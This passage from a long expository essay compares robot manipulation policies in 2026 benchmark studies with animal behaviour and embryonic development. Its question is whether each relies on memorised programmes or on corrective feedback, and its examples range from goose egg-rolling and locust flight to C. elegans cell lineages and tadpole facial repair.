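These failures may occur because the policies play back memorised movements, as Zhou and colleagues suggest, or because they continually correct their movements towards a place they remember from training. A policy playing back memorised movements would use the camera at most once, to recognise the scene, so interfering with the camera during the task can help distinguish the two explanations.

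When Fei and colleagues replaced all camera images with black frames, success fell to nearly zero. This rules out a completely blind script, but black frames also hide which scene the robot is in, and the networks had never seen anything like them in training. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) reports a more informative test on six models. The researchers delayed, froze or replayed the images from one of the robot's two cameras while the other stayed up to date. Success rates fell from 92.5–98.8 per cent to 16.6–34.5 per cent. Old images still show the right scene and would not affect a script that was already running. However, the two cameras contradicted each other, which may have caused some of the failures.

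One of these models, LingBot-VA, predicts future images as well as actions, so the researchers could run it on its own predictions after a single real observation of the scene. Without further visual feedback, it was running open loop with respect to vision, and its success rate fell from 97.0 to 53.8 per cent overall. On the long tasks it fell to 22 per cent, as one would expect if prediction errors build up.

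The closest counterpart to sticky actions is a set of tests in *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which interfered with the commands that seven policies sent to a robot arm. Dropping between 5 and 20 per cent of the commands left the policies with an average of 70 per cent of their normal success rate. The Brute lost much more, although the tasks are too different for a strict comparison. Delaying every command by one, three or five steps left the policies with only 48 per cent on average. The delay result is more revealing because objects in these scenes mostly stay where they are until the robot touches them, so a script played five steps late would simply finish five steps later. A policy that corrects itself does worse under delay because its corrections arrive too late to fit the error.

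*Let It Be Simple* (2026) demonstrates recovery directly by comparing a policy that receives the arm's measured position with one that does not. The second policy predicted the recorded demonstrations just as accurately, but often failed when controlling the arm. The researchers saved the exact state of the simulation just before the grasp in some of these failed attempts and let each policy continue from there. The policy without position measurements recovered only 5.6 per cent of them. The policy with measurements recovered 94.4 per cent, even though the other policy had begun the attempts, which shows that it was not replaying a fixed sequence of movements.

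Policies differ in which sensor they rely on. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) reports that corrupting the arm position sent to OpenVLA-OFT made no difference, presumably because that policy finds the arm in the camera image. When the errors displaced the arm's movements themselves by 2 centimetres, its success rate fell from 96 to 47 per cent. The policy does use feedback, but it can't reliably make up for errors of that size.

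Much of this feedback seems to concern the robot's own hand. In the LIBERO-VPro tests, the six models averaged 81 to 93 per cent success when masks covered the target object to varying degrees. Hiding the gripper reduced success far more. Distractors of the same colour or shape as the target did little harm, but when another object stood in the target's usual place, π0.5 succeeded in 22 per cent of trials and OpenVLA-OFT in 4 per cent. On a real robot arm, π0.5 succeeded in all ten normal trials of a pick-and-place task, but in only one of ten with a distractor in the target's usual place.

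The evidence therefore favours the second explanation. These policies use feedback to bring the hand to its destination, but the destination often comes from memory. They have some persistence and little plasticity, the reverse of the snake's strike. You can't tell from an undisturbed run whether an arm is reaching for a remembered place or for the bottle it sees, because the movement is the same until somebody moves the bottle. Nor can you tell the cart that senses its error from the blind cart in the trough if nothing disturbs them.

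### Where the remembered place comes from

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the requested object with another one and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of six models went almost exclusively to the object's old place, and π0.5 reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials. In a second test, the researchers left the scene unchanged but asked for a different object in it. Three models, including OpenVLA-OFT, used the scene to select a remembered place and went where its original task would have taken them. π0 and its relatives used the instruction instead, and usually went to where the newly requested object had stood in training.

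In π0.5, the part of the network that links the object's name to the image followed the object to its new position, even when the arm did not. To test whether this information affected the arm, Zhang and colleagues blocked two routes from the instruction to the action, one at a time. One route passes through the image, and the other runs directly from the words to the movement. By a stricter count, the unaltered model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. With everything in its usual place, the model still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials without the direct route.

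So π0.5 had learned both to find the object by sight and to go to a remembered place, and it usually relied on memory. Both had always led to the same spot in training, so the demonstrations didn't favour either. Zhang and colleagues used this finding to correct the model without retraining it, by strengthening the effect of sight and removing that of memory while the model generates its movements. On one LIBERO-PRO suite with moved objects, success rose from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent, though the robot still failed more often than not.

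### Better scores since 2025

Newer models do much better on some of these tests. *Libra-VLA* (2026) reports an average of 79.5 per cent on LIBERO-Plus for a model trained only on the original LIBERO tasks. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 per cent, 2.1 points above π0.5. It also reports 96.2 per cent when the arm starts in a new pose, the test on which π0 scored 6.6 per cent. *ΔWAM* states that its method does not by itself handle large rearrangements of the objects.

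How far such gains extend depends on what the training varied. *LIBERO-RIG* compared OpenVLA-OFT with a version trained further on LIBERO-Plus's perturbations. The extra training raised success with a shifted camera from 59 to 79 per cent. But the two versions stayed within 2 percentage points of each other on faults that leave the image unchanged, such as a rotation of the frame in which the arm carries out its commands.

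The choice of benchmark matters too. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) audited five robot benchmarks for problems such as tasks a policy can solve by a shortcut. LIBERO and another popular benchmark, CALVIN, failed several checks. RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 failed fewer, but researchers cite them far less often as evidence of progress.

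## Animal movements that continue without sensory guidance

A greylag goose retrieving an egg can act like a robot arm that closes its gripper where a bottle usually stands. When she sees an egg just outside her nest, she stretches her neck, puts her bill over the egg and draws it back towards her. The egg wobbles as it rolls, and she keeps it on course with small sideways movements of the bill. Konrad Lorenz and Nikolaas Tinbergen, two founders of ethology (the biological study of behaviour), analysed this act in *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938). In their best-known experiment, they took the egg away after the goose had begun to pull.

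### One act with two components

The goose went on drawing her bill back to the nest with no egg under it, but the sideways movements stopped. The egg must therefore have been guiding the sideways movements but not the pull. A single act lasting a few seconds thus contains both a fixed component and a guided one. Lorenz and Tinbergen called the fixed component an instinctive behaviour pattern and the guided one a taxis, a movement steered by a stimulus.

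Lorenz also called such movements "fixed patterns". According to Eibl-Eibesfeldt (1958), he did so because all members of a species perform them in the same way, which suggested that the animals inherit the timing of the individual muscle actions.

The division suits the task. Like the cart on the ridge, an egg pulled by a narrow bill tends to slip further once it has slipped a little to one side, so only feedback can keep it in place. Much less can go wrong in the direction of the pull, since the goose is on the nest and the movement ends at her breast.

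She also uses her eyes before she starts the pull, which in this respect resembles the snake's strike. *The Greylag Goose* describes her looking at the egg, looking away and looking back, then moving her head towards it several times before stretching out her neck. If she loses the egg on the way, she can see it outside the nest and begin again.

Taking the egg away removed only the feedback it provided. The goose could still feel the position of her neck, and she may have used this to bring her bill back to the nest. The experiment therefore shows that the pull needs no feedback from the egg, but does not show that it needs no feedback at all.

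### The wasp that repeats her routine

A well-known example of rigid behaviour comes from a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The female paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to the entrance of her burrow, goes inside briefly, then comes out and pulls it in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres away while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in again. In the familiar version of the story, she repeats this for as long as the experimenter keeps moving the cricket, and once did so forty times. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter popularised the story, and Hofstadter coined "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical.

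Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the story to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported in 1879 that a wasp repeated her routine forty times as he kept moving her cricket. Fabre also described a second colony of the same species, where the wasps pulled the cricket straight in after a few attempts. Wasps at another site repeated the routine every time, and Fabre decided that the flexible wasps were exceptions. Two American entomologists, George and Elizabeth Peckham, later tested one wasp on three days, and each time she broke her routine after they had moved her prey four to seven times.

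A 1931 popular science book reported both Fabre's forty repetitions and the Peckhams' different result. Keijzer identifies it as the probable source for Dean Wooldridge, an engineer who retold the story in 1963 but left out the Peckhams' result and Fabre's name. Dennett and Hofstadter quoted Wooldridge.

Later field studies also gave mixed results. One species of the related genus *Ammophila* repeated the routine up to twenty times before breaking out of it, and another no more than three or four times. In the most systematic test, published in 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps to as many as 15 different places around the burrow. Twelve wasps repeated the routine all 15 times, ten broke out of it, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons.

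The repetition may also be useful. Some wasps turn round inside the burrow so they can come out head first and seize the prey. A wasp that skipped the visit would have to find another way to turn. Brockmann thought repositioning the prey each time was almost certainly an adaptation, because prey can easily get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards.

Even the wasp that repeats her routine forty times uses feedback. She notices that the cricket has gone, finds it and brings it back from wherever the experimenter has put it. A wasp running a fixed programme would close her jaws on nothing and back into the burrow without her prey, much as the goose pulls without her egg. The stubborn wasps use feedback within each step but very little across the routine as a whole, and they lack a way to use repeated failures to change the order of the steps.

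In one *Ammophila* species, a single nest inspection can influence how many caterpillars a wasp delivers for the rest of the day and sometimes the next. The Dutch ethologist Gerard Baerends and his wife studied this species, which maintains several nests at once. They replaced natural nests with plaster ones so that they could change the number of caterpillars inside. The wasp visited each nest without prey, checked the larva and its remaining food, and adjusted how many caterpillars she then brought.

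### A wingbeat without sensation

Cutting an animal's sensory nerves can remove more of its feedback. According to *The Central Nervous Control of Insect Flight*, a retrospective on this research, most biologists before 1961 thought that rhythmic movements such as flying and swimming were chains of reflexes, in which sensations from one movement shape the next. In *The Central Nervous Control of Flight in a Locust*, Wilson (1961) tested this on the desert locust, which beats its wings about 17 times a second.

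Wilson first recorded the signals from the wings to the nerve cord. They seemed to carry enough information to time every beat, so the reflex theory was plausible. He then cut the nerves that carry sensation from the wings. Five locusts treated this way still beat their wings when tethered in a stream of air, and the wings still twisted normally, with the hind pair slightly ahead of the front pair.

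Wilson went on removing parts until, in three preparations, only the head, the nerve cord and a strip of cuticle remained. When air blew on the head, the nerves that had once led to the flight muscles still carried regular bursts of signals, between 4 and 10 a second. The wind kept the rhythm going but did not set its timing, because the hairs on the head respond to wind with a continuous stream of impulses. In other preparations, he replaced the wind with short bursts of electric shocks, at two bursts per second. Between bursts, the wing muscles went through four or five cycles.

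Biologists now call a circuit of this kind a central pattern generator. It needs something to switch it on, but this need not be sensory input. In *A muscarinic cholinergic mechanism underlies activation of the central pattern generator* (2008), Buhl, Schildberger and Stevenson used a drug to start the flight rhythm in locusts whose sensory nerves they had cut.

The rhythm was much slower without sensation from the wings. Three of Wilson's five locusts beat their wings 8, 9 and 11 times a second, and the other two at about half the normal rate. Wilson thought the lost sensation was the main cause. The operation also disconnected some of the muscles that lower the wings, but in another locust one of these muscles had stopped firing by itself without slowing the beat. The upstroke muscles also fired later in the cycle than normal. Three locusts had a milder operation that cut only some of the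 sensory nerves, and on long runs they produced half to three-quarters of the lift needed to carry their weight. However, Wilson noted that other kinds of surgery weakened flight about as much.

Wilson and Gettrup (1963), in *A Stretch Reflex Controlling Wingbeat Frequency in Grasshoppers*, concluded that the locust uses both the central pattern and reflexes. According to *A reconsideration of the central pattern generator concept for locust flight*, researchers at first supposed that the reflexes only slowly adjusted average performance. Later experiments found that sense organs at the base of the wing can also affect the timing of single beats. The same retrospective quotes a late paper in which Wilson wrote that feedback matters for "the correction of errors inherent in genetically determined motor programs".

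These experiments are strong evidence that a nervous system can produce a complex sequence of actions without sensory feedback. They are weaker evidence that goal-directed behaviour can work this way, because a wingbeat alone doesn't take a locust anywhere in particular. The locust still needs its senses to stay level and hold a course in gusty air.

### Pointing with an arm that has no feeling

In experiments published in 1978 and 1979, Andres Polit and Emilio Bizzi trained three rhesus monkeys to turn the forearm towards a target and hold it there for about a second to earn a reward. The monkeys could not see the arm. The researchers then cut the sensory roots of the spinal nerves from both arms. This stopped sensation from the arms, a condition called deafferentation, but commands from the brain could still reach the muscles.

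The monkeys could still point at the targets after the operation. In tests both before and after it, the researchers unexpectedly pushed the forearm to a new position before the monkey began to move it. The forearm still went accurately to the target, whether the push had moved it away from the target, towards it or even past it. After the operation, the monkeys could neither see nor feel the arm, so they could not detect the push and allow for it.

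This result rules out a programme that specifies only how far to move the joint, since a push would then leave an error equal to its full size, and the monkeys' arms made no such error. Suppose the elbow is bent at 60 degrees, the target is at 90, and the brain sends a command to bend it by 30 degrees more. If a push has already moved the elbow to 75 degrees, the command will take it to 105, which is 15 degrees past the target.

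Polit and Bizzi explained the result with the equilibrium-point hypothesis, which Anatol Feldman had developed in the 1960s. Muscles behave somewhat like springs, pulling harder when something stretches them. The elbow has one group of muscles that bends it and another that straightens it, so it comes to rest at the angle where the two pulls balance. In a simple version, let the bending muscles pull towards an angle A with stiffness k₁, and the straightening muscles towards an angle B with stiffness k₂. The pulls balance when

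k₁ · (A − θ) = k₂ · (θ − B), so that θ = (k₁A + k₂B) / (k₁ + k₂).

If A is 120 degrees and B is 20, equal stiffness gives a resting angle of 70 degrees, and making the bending muscles three times as stiff as the others gives 95 degrees. The brain can therefore set the final angle through how strongly it activates each muscle group. The formula does not include the starting angle, so the arm settles at the same angle from any start within reach. The cart in the trough behaves the same way, except that the nervous system can change the arm's resting point.

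Under this hypothesis, a fixed programme can therefore show persistence and plasticity, but only against some perturbations. If a push ends before the movement is over, the arm still reaches the intended angle. A steady load shifts the resting angle by the load's torque divided by k₁ + k₂. Tensing both groups of muscles makes the arm stiffer, which reduces this error but takes more effort.

A more serious limit appeared when Polit and Bizzi changed the monkeys' usual posture relative to the arm apparatus. Intact monkeys could adjust their pointing, still without seeing the arm, but the deafferented monkeys missed. Their muscles presumably still brought the elbow to the angle that had worked in the old posture, but that angle no longer pointed at the target. The muscles' springiness could correct an error in the elbow's starting angle, but it could not supply the different final angle that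 the new posture required. The monkeys had learned the task with their sensation intact, so the programme's accuracy also depended on earlier feedback. Polit and Bizzi concluded that feedback plays a major part in updating such programmes.

### Disputes over the balance point

In *Posture control and trajectory formation during arm movement*, Bizzi, Accornero and colleagues (1984) tested whether the brain switches the balance point to the target all at once and lets the springs do the rest. They held a monkey's forearm still while the animal tried to move it, then let go. A sudden switch should have produced the full pull almost immediately, but the acceleration after release grew with the time the arm had been held, and took about 400 milliseconds to level off.

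The experimenters also forced the arm to the target early. In deafferented monkeys, the arm then moved back towards the starting position before coming forward again. The balance point must have been moving gradually from the start to the target, with the arm returning to wherever that point was at the time. This is persistence in a strict sense, and it occurred without sensory feedback that the arm had left its course.

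A stronger objection came from *Rapid Adaptation to Coriolis Perturbations of Arm Trajectory* (Lackner and Dizio, 1994), an experiment in which people reached forward while their bodies were rotating. Rotation produces a Coriolis force, which pushes sideways on anything moving towards or away from the centre. The force is proportional to the speed of the hand, so it disappears when the hand stops. In a room turning ten times a minute, a hand moving at one metre per second receives a sideways acceleration of about a fifth of gravity.

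If the muscles act as springs with a preset balance point, the force produced by rotation should bend the hand's path but not change where the reach ends. But in the first reaches, both the path and the endpoint shifted in the direction of the force. With practice, people became accurate again, even without seeing the hand. When the rotation stopped, they made errors in the opposite direction, as if they were still compensating for the force.

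Feldman and other defenders replied that the hypothesis predicts an unchanged endpoint only if the commands to the muscles stay the same, and that an unfamiliar force may lead the nervous system to change them. This is possible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test without evidence other than the missed endpoint that the commands changed.

The other main account of these errors is that the brain learns internal models, neural structures that estimate the forces in a task and work out the commands it requires. For example, the commands for lifting a bottle of milk differ according to whether the bottle looks full or empty (Shadmehr, 2005). This account fits well with the errors that occurred after the rotation stopped. But defenders of the equilibrium-point hypothesis answered that people could also adapt by learning a different path for the balance point, without calculating forces.

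The two sides also disagreed about the arm's stiffness. In 1996, Hiroaki Gomi and Mitsuo Kawato measured how strongly people's arms resisted small pushes during a reach. They found the arm too soft to follow a balance point moving along a simple path, so the balance point would have had to take a complicated one. Paul Gribble, David Ostry and colleagues replied with a more realistic simulation of muscles and reflexes, in which simple commands were enough.

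In Feldman's version of the hypothesis, the brain sets the muscle length at which spinal neurons begin to activate the muscle. Those neurons receive signals from stretch sensors, so part of the "spring" is a reflex, a feedback loop through the spinal cord. An intact arm that returns to its course after a push may therefore be using feedback even if the brain sends no new command. The deafferented monkeys had lost these reflexes, so their results remain the better evidence for open-loop stability. But the apparatus allowed only the elbow to move. In a free arm, a torque at one joint also moves the others, which makes it harder for a set of preset springs to produce an accurate reach.

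### Correcting only the errors that matter

Intact animals can change a movement after it has been planned or begun. When a monkey is reaching for a target and the target shifts, the activity of cells in the motor cortex is interrupted, and activity suited to the new target replaces it. This can happen even after the hand has started to move. A theory of movement therefore has to explain which perturbations the nervous system corrects and which it does not.

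Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan proposed in *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* (2002) that the brain uses a rule to turn the estimated state of the body into the next command, rather than planning one correct trajectory and keeping the body on it. The rule corrects only deviations that interfere with the task, because corrections take effort and add noise, since stronger muscle commands are more variable.

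A simplified form of their own mathematical example shows why. Suppose two fingers must press with a total force of 10 newtons. One presses with 7 and the other with 4, so the total is 1 newton too high. Let u₁ and u₂ be the corrections, each with random noise whose standard deviation is a fraction σ of its size. If effort costs nothing, the expected squared error is

(1 + u₁ + u₂)² + σ² · (u₁² + u₂²).

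This is smallest when u₁ = u₂ = −1 / (2 + σ²). With noise of 10 per cent, each finger should reduce its force by almost half a newton, leaving forces of about 6.5 and 3.5 newtons. A controller that kept to a plan of 5 newtons per finger would have to change the forces by −2 and +1 newtons. Its corrections would add about 0.22 newtons of noise to the total, compared with 0.07 for the optimal rule. If the fingers had started at 7 and 3 newtons, the optimal rule would have made no correction, since the total would already have been right.

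The theory predicts that variation will build up where it does not affect the result. This matches an old observation that people repeat the result of a skilled movement more consistently than the movements of the individual joints. A fixed programme with noise would also produce variation, but it would not confine the variation to directions that leave the result unchanged.

Joseph Nashed, Frédéric Crevecoeur and Stephen Scott tested the prediction in 2012. They asked people to reach for either a small round target or a wide bar, and pushed the arm sideways during some reaches. People brought the hand back to the round target but let it continue to a new place along the bar's width, because a sideways error mattered only for the round target.

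Antoine De Comite, Crevecoeur and Philippe Lefèvre went further in 2021 by changing the shape of the target during the reach. The muscles' responses to a push reflected the new shape within 150 milliseconds of the change. Visual information normally takes about 100 milliseconds to affect a movement, so the rule for correcting a push seems to have changed in about 50. This is difficult to reconcile with a programme that sets the corrections before the movement begins.

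Other evidence suggests that people rely partly on habit instead of recalculating everything. In *Muscle coordination is habitual rather than optimal* (2012), Aymar de Rugy, Gerald Loeb and Timothy Carroll used recordings from people's wrist muscles to control a simulated wrist. When the researchers made one simulated muscle useless, people increased the activity of all their muscles, including the useless one. When the researchers made one muscle unusually noisy, people kept using it, although relying on the others would have been optimal. People adjusted their effort to reach the target but kept their habitual division of work between the muscles.

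## Embryos: fixed cell lineages and self-correcting development

Most animals begin as a single cell and grow into a particular kind of body with no brain to direct the process. Biologists often say that the embryo follows a genetic programme. Ernst Mayr, who built his account of goals in nature on this idea, did not limit it to scripts that run the same way whatever happens.

### Mayr's programme

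Mayr (2004), in *What Makes Biology Unique*, distinguished goal-directed processes from those that merely come to an end. A hot iron cools and a falling stone stops at the ground because of natural laws, and Mayr called such processes "teleomatic". A falling stone may kill someone, but it would be misleading to say that it was programmed to do so. A bird's migration and an embryo's growth are "teleonomic", which means that an evolved programme directs them.

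He defined a programme as "coded or prearranged information" that controls a process and leads it towards a goal. The programme exists before the process starts, so the goal does not have to act from the future. On this account, a cat can crouch at an empty mousehole because its goal is already in its nervous system. The ball in the bowl has no goal, because no programme controls it.

In Mayr's account, the programme is therefore the source of goal-directedness, not an alternative to feedback. He accepted that negative feedback plays an important part in development but did not think it was the essence of a goal-directed process. In his view, the programme starts the process, and feedback makes the organism reach its goal more precisely.

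A programme in this sense need not be fixed. In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, Mayr (1961) wrote that genetic programming is "only in part rigid" and compared two birds. A young cowbird, raised in another species' nest, seeks out other cowbirds as soon as it is independent, although it has never seen one. A newly hatched gosling follows the first moving object it can and treats it as its parent. Mayr later called a programme "closed" if the DNA contains complete instructions and "open" if experience can add instructions, as it does for the gosling. He also suggested that each stage of an embryo, together with its surroundings, acts as a programme for the next stage.

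This flexibility makes the theory hard to test. Mayr acknowledged that biologists infer the programme from what the organism does, so any embryo that develops reliably seems to confirm that it has one. Biologists can use experiments to answer the narrower question of whether each cell in an embryo follows a fixed sequence of steps or adjusts them to what it senses.

### Roux's half embryo and Driesch's whole one

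In 1888, the German embryologist Wilhelm Roux reported killing one cell of two-cell frog embryos with a hot needle. The surviving cell often developed into half an embryo, as Roux's theory predicted. He believed that each division gives the two daughter cells different instructions, which each cell then carries out by itself.

Hans Driesch tried a similar experiment on sea urchins in 1891, but he shook the two cells apart. At first, an isolated cell divided as if it were still half of an embryo and formed an open bowl of cells. The bowl then closed and often developed into a complete but smaller larva. Driesch also pressed embryos between glass plates, which forced the cells to divide in a flat layer and put their nuclei in unusual places. Many still became normal larvae after he released them. If each nucleus had carried instructions for only one part of the body, those parts should have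 formed in the wrong places.

Roux had left the dead cell attached to the living one. In 1895, the American biologist Thomas Hunt Morgan found that the surviving frog cell could form a whole embryo if he turned the egg upside down after killing the other cell. In 1910, J. F. McClendon removed one of the two cells completely, and the other developed into a whole embryo. Evidently, the dead cell in Roux's experiment had still been affecting the living one, which had seemed to follow its own instructions but was partly responding to its surroundings.

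Driesch's cells had limits too. The contents of a sea urchin's egg differ from top to bottom, but the first two divisions run in that direction, so each of the first four cells gets a share of everything. When later experimenters separated the top and bottom halves of an eight-cell embryo, the top half usually formed only a hollow ball.

Driesch argued that no machine could be cut in two and have each half become a complete machine. He concluded that a non-physical agent, which he called entelechy, must guide the embryo. His argument fails if every cell carries the full set of rules and its neighbours determine which rules it follows. Mayr rejected entelechy as no explanation, but he accepted that some of the observations behind such theories were correct.

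### A worm with the same cells every time

The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent worm about a millimetre long, looks like a much better case for a fixed programme. In 1983, John Sulston, Einhard Schierenberg, John White and Nichol Thomson published a complete record of its cell divisions from egg to hatching, which they had traced by watching living embryos under a microscope. The embryo produces 671 cells. In hermaphrodites, the sex that can fertilise its own eggs, 113 of these die at predictable points, leaving 558 at hatching. An adult hermaphrodite has 959 body cells, excluding eggs and sperm, and 302 of them are neurons.

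Nearly every worm goes through the same cell divisions and loses the same cells. The cells' positions also vary little from worm to worm. *Untwisting the Caenorhabditis elegans embryo* followed eight embryos after they had begun to twitch and coil, and found certain skin cells in much the same places in each.

Sulston and his colleagues also killed individual cells with a laser. Usually no other cell replaced the dead one, and the worm lacked the parts that cell would have produced, while the rest of the lineage carried on. One exception is in the larva, where either of two cells in the developing gonad can become the anchor cell, which later organises the opening for laying eggs. In an undisturbed worm, which of the two does so is random. Judith Kimble reported in 1981 that when she killed one of them early enough with a laser, the other became the anchor cell.

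The laser experiments suggested that most of the worm's cells develop independently, but moving cells showed that gut formation depends on contact between two of them. At the four-cell stage, a cell called EMS is about to divide into E, which produces the entire gut, and MS, which produces mainly muscle and part of the throat. In 1992, Bob Goldstein removed EMS early in this stage and grew it alone, and it made no gut. It did make gut if he put it back in contact with its neighbour P2, but not with either of the other two cells. EMS could also make gut alone if he removed it later, presumably because it had already received P2's signal.

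Goldstein then placed P2 against the opposite side of EMS. The gut came from whichever daughter touched P2, even when that daughter would normally have become MS. In 1987, James Priess and Nichol Thomson had exchanged two sister cells that normally have different descendants. The embryos developed normally, so each cell must have taken over the other's role. If each cell had followed its own stored script, the wrong tissues would have formed in both places.

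### Why the same result every time does not prove a script

A lineage chart records what happens in undisturbed embryos. In these embryos, EMS always makes gut on the same side because P2 is always on that side. The chart therefore cannot show whether EMS responds to P2, just as a list of moves from a deterministic Atari game cannot show whether the player was watching the screen.

Killing a cell is a disturbance that tests whether the embryo can replace a missing part. If it cannot, the remaining cells may still be responding to their surroundings, just as a thermostat still uses feedback even though it cannot replace a broken boiler.

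Jelier and colleagues (2016), in *Compensatory Cell Movements Confer Robustness to Mechanical Deformation during Embryonic Development*, compressed worm embryos and tracked each cell under a microscope. The compression removed no cells, but it moved many of them relative to their neighbours and severely distorted the embryo's axes. A large-scale movement of cells then corrected the distortion. By killing selected cells, the researchers found that only a few were necessary for the correction. One of these, ABarppap, appeared to generate force, and it changed dramatically as it moved back among its proper neighbours.

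This is persistence in an animal famous for its fixed cell lineage. A lineage chart would not show it, because cells can move back into place without changing their ancestry. Specific cells are necessary, and one of them seems to push, which suggests that the embryo is responding actively and not just springing back into shape.

Some correction may nevertheless come from mechanics alone. *Computable early Caenorhabditis elegans embryo with a phase field model* simulated the first few cells as soft bodies inside an eggshell. When the simulated shell was squeezed to about half its normal width, as real embryos often are during microscopy, cells that divided at the wrong time tended to settle into a flat arrangement. In an uncompressed shell, the cells reached the correct contacts with their neighbours at every stage tested, regardless of when they divided. The roomier shell acts like the trough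 under the blind cart, at least for errors of timing. *Actomyosin-based Self-organization of cell internalization during C. elegans gastrulation* proposes a similar role for mechanics at a later stage, when some cells move inside the embryo. Mechanical links between neighbouring cells could draw the surface closed over the cells that move inside, without a separate instruction for each cell, although direct evidence for this was lacking.

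The embryo has less room to correct an error that affects the next division. P2's signal also sets the direction in which EMS divides. In *Physically asymmetric division of the C. elegans zygote ensures invariably successful embryogenesis*, researchers changed the sizes of the first two cells, which are normally unequal. In 12 of 55 such embryos, EMS began to divide more than 35 degrees away from the usual direction. Four of the 12 corrected the angle just before the division finished, and all four lived. In the other eight, the daughter cells ended up in the wrong places, the error spread through later stages, and the embryos died. The worm's early development therefore corrects some errors but amplifies others.

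### Tadpoles that repair their faces

Frog embryos can correct much larger errors. Vandenberg, Adams and Levin (2012), in *Normalized Shape and Location of Perturbed Craniofacial Structures in the Xenopus Tadpole*, disturbed facial development in *Xenopus laevis*, the African clawed frog, and followed the tadpoles as they grew. Malformed jaws and gill arches moved towards their normal shape and position over the first months. According to Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles*, the 2012 measurements showed that the faces had normalised before metamorphosis, although people sometimes attribute the correction to metamorphosis, when a tadpole rebuilds its whole head anyway.

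Pinet and colleagues produced facial defects in four ways. They injected some embryos with a molecule that blocks a gene needed for cartilage, and exposed others to ethanol or to one of two drugs, thioridazine and ICI 118,551. They then scored the cartilage of the head at stage 45, when tadpoles begin to feed, and again at stage 49, still well before metamorphosis:

| Treatment | Defect counted | Stage 45 | Stage 49 |
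|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-blocking molecule | Any malformation | about 80% | 43% |
| Thioridazine | Severe malformation | over 60% | 13% |
| Ethanol | Severe malformation | 24% | 12% |
| ICI 118,551 | Severe or missing cartilage | 90–98% | 90–98% |

No more than 10 per cent of untreated tadpoles had moderate or severe malformations at any stage. The researchers had to preserve the tadpoles before staining the cartilage, so the percentages for each stage come from different animals. Deaths among the worst-affected tadpoles would also have lowered the percentages. But photographs of the same living tadpoles at both stages show the faces improving, and most thioridazine-treated tadpoles that began with misshapen eyes matched the controls by stage 50.

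The correction was often incomplete. After thioridazine treatment, the angle between the nostrils and the midline was more than 10 degrees off at stage 45 and less than 3 degrees off at stage 49. The corners of the mouth no longer differed statistically from normal. However, some tadpoles corrected only one eye. In the group that received the gene-blocking molecule, the affected eye regained a more normal shape but stayed too small. The tadpoles given ICI 118,551 hardly improved, and Pinet and colleagues inferred that a tadpole can reshape cartilage at this age but cannot make a missing piece.

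Self-correction can also fail for reasons other than missing parts. In *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025) compared thioridazine with ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug. At stage 45, one of the cartilages that shape the face was misaligned to a similar degree in both groups. By stage 49, the error had disappeared in the thioridazine group and grown in the ivermectin group. The lower jaw narrowed further in every ivermectin-treated tadpole, and their eyes, which had looked normal at first, became misshapen. The size of the initial error therefore did not determine whether the tadpoles could correct it. Ivermectin may have damaged something the correction depends on. Jones and colleagues suggest that the nervous system plays a part, because the two groups also had very different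 patterns of nerves in the face.

They call a group "corrected" when its measurements no longer differ significantly from those of untreated tadpoles, so a modest remaining defect could go unnoticed in a small group. Even the thioridazine group still had slightly abnormal jaw cartilages at stage 49.

It is harder to tell whether tadpoles detect their errors or merely grow in a way that shrinks them. Pinet and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the facial cartilages of normal tadpoles also become more alike before metamorphosis. Either kind of correction would produce this, just as both kinds produced identical paths in the two carts. A change in what the tissue does is a better clue, because a fixed programme would not change its actions in response to an error. Jones and colleagues found that two genes for enzymes that break down the material between cells, and a gene for the hormone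 prolactin, were slightly more active, but only in the tadpoles that were correcting their faces. This difference could also be an after-effect of thioridazine, and the researchers did not block the enzymes to see whether the faces would then stay malformed.

### Flatworms with two heads

Regeneration gives a clearer example of a body returning to a particular form, even the wrong one. Planarian flatworms can regrow a head and tail from a middle piece. Babcock and McShea describe experiments by Michael Levin and colleagues in which a temporary change to the electrical state of such a piece made it grow a head at each end. When the experimenters later cut off both heads, the worm grew two again, and it did so after every further cut, although its genes had not changed.

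A treatment can change what a worm will later regrow without visibly changing the worm. Fallon Durant, Levin and colleagues reported in 2017 that some treated worms grew back with one head and looked normal, but could still produce two-headed worms when the researchers cut them again in plain water.

These results count strongly against the idea that genes alone determine the final body, because a past event also affects it and the worm's tissues somehow retain that effect. Levin interprets this as a change to a stored target, like turning the dial on a thermostat. A simpler explanation is that the tissues have two stable states, one that produces one head and one that produces two, and that the treatment switches them from one to the other. A light switch also stays in whichever position it was left in, and it contains no representation of either position. To support Levin's interpretation,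 researchers would have to identify what the tissue compares with the target and show that changing this comparison changes what grows.

### Guidance from outside the cell

*An externalist teleology* (Babcock and McShea, 2021) uses embryos to argue, against Mayr, that genes do not guide development. It treats a cell's genes like the homing turtle's brain, as an essential mechanism that provides no guidance. The genes control which proteins the cell makes but contain no map of the body. A cell in a developing backbone needs information about its position from something about as large as the backbone, such as a chemical gradient. In sea urchins, for instance, a field that spans much of the embryo appears to guide the cells that build the skeleton.

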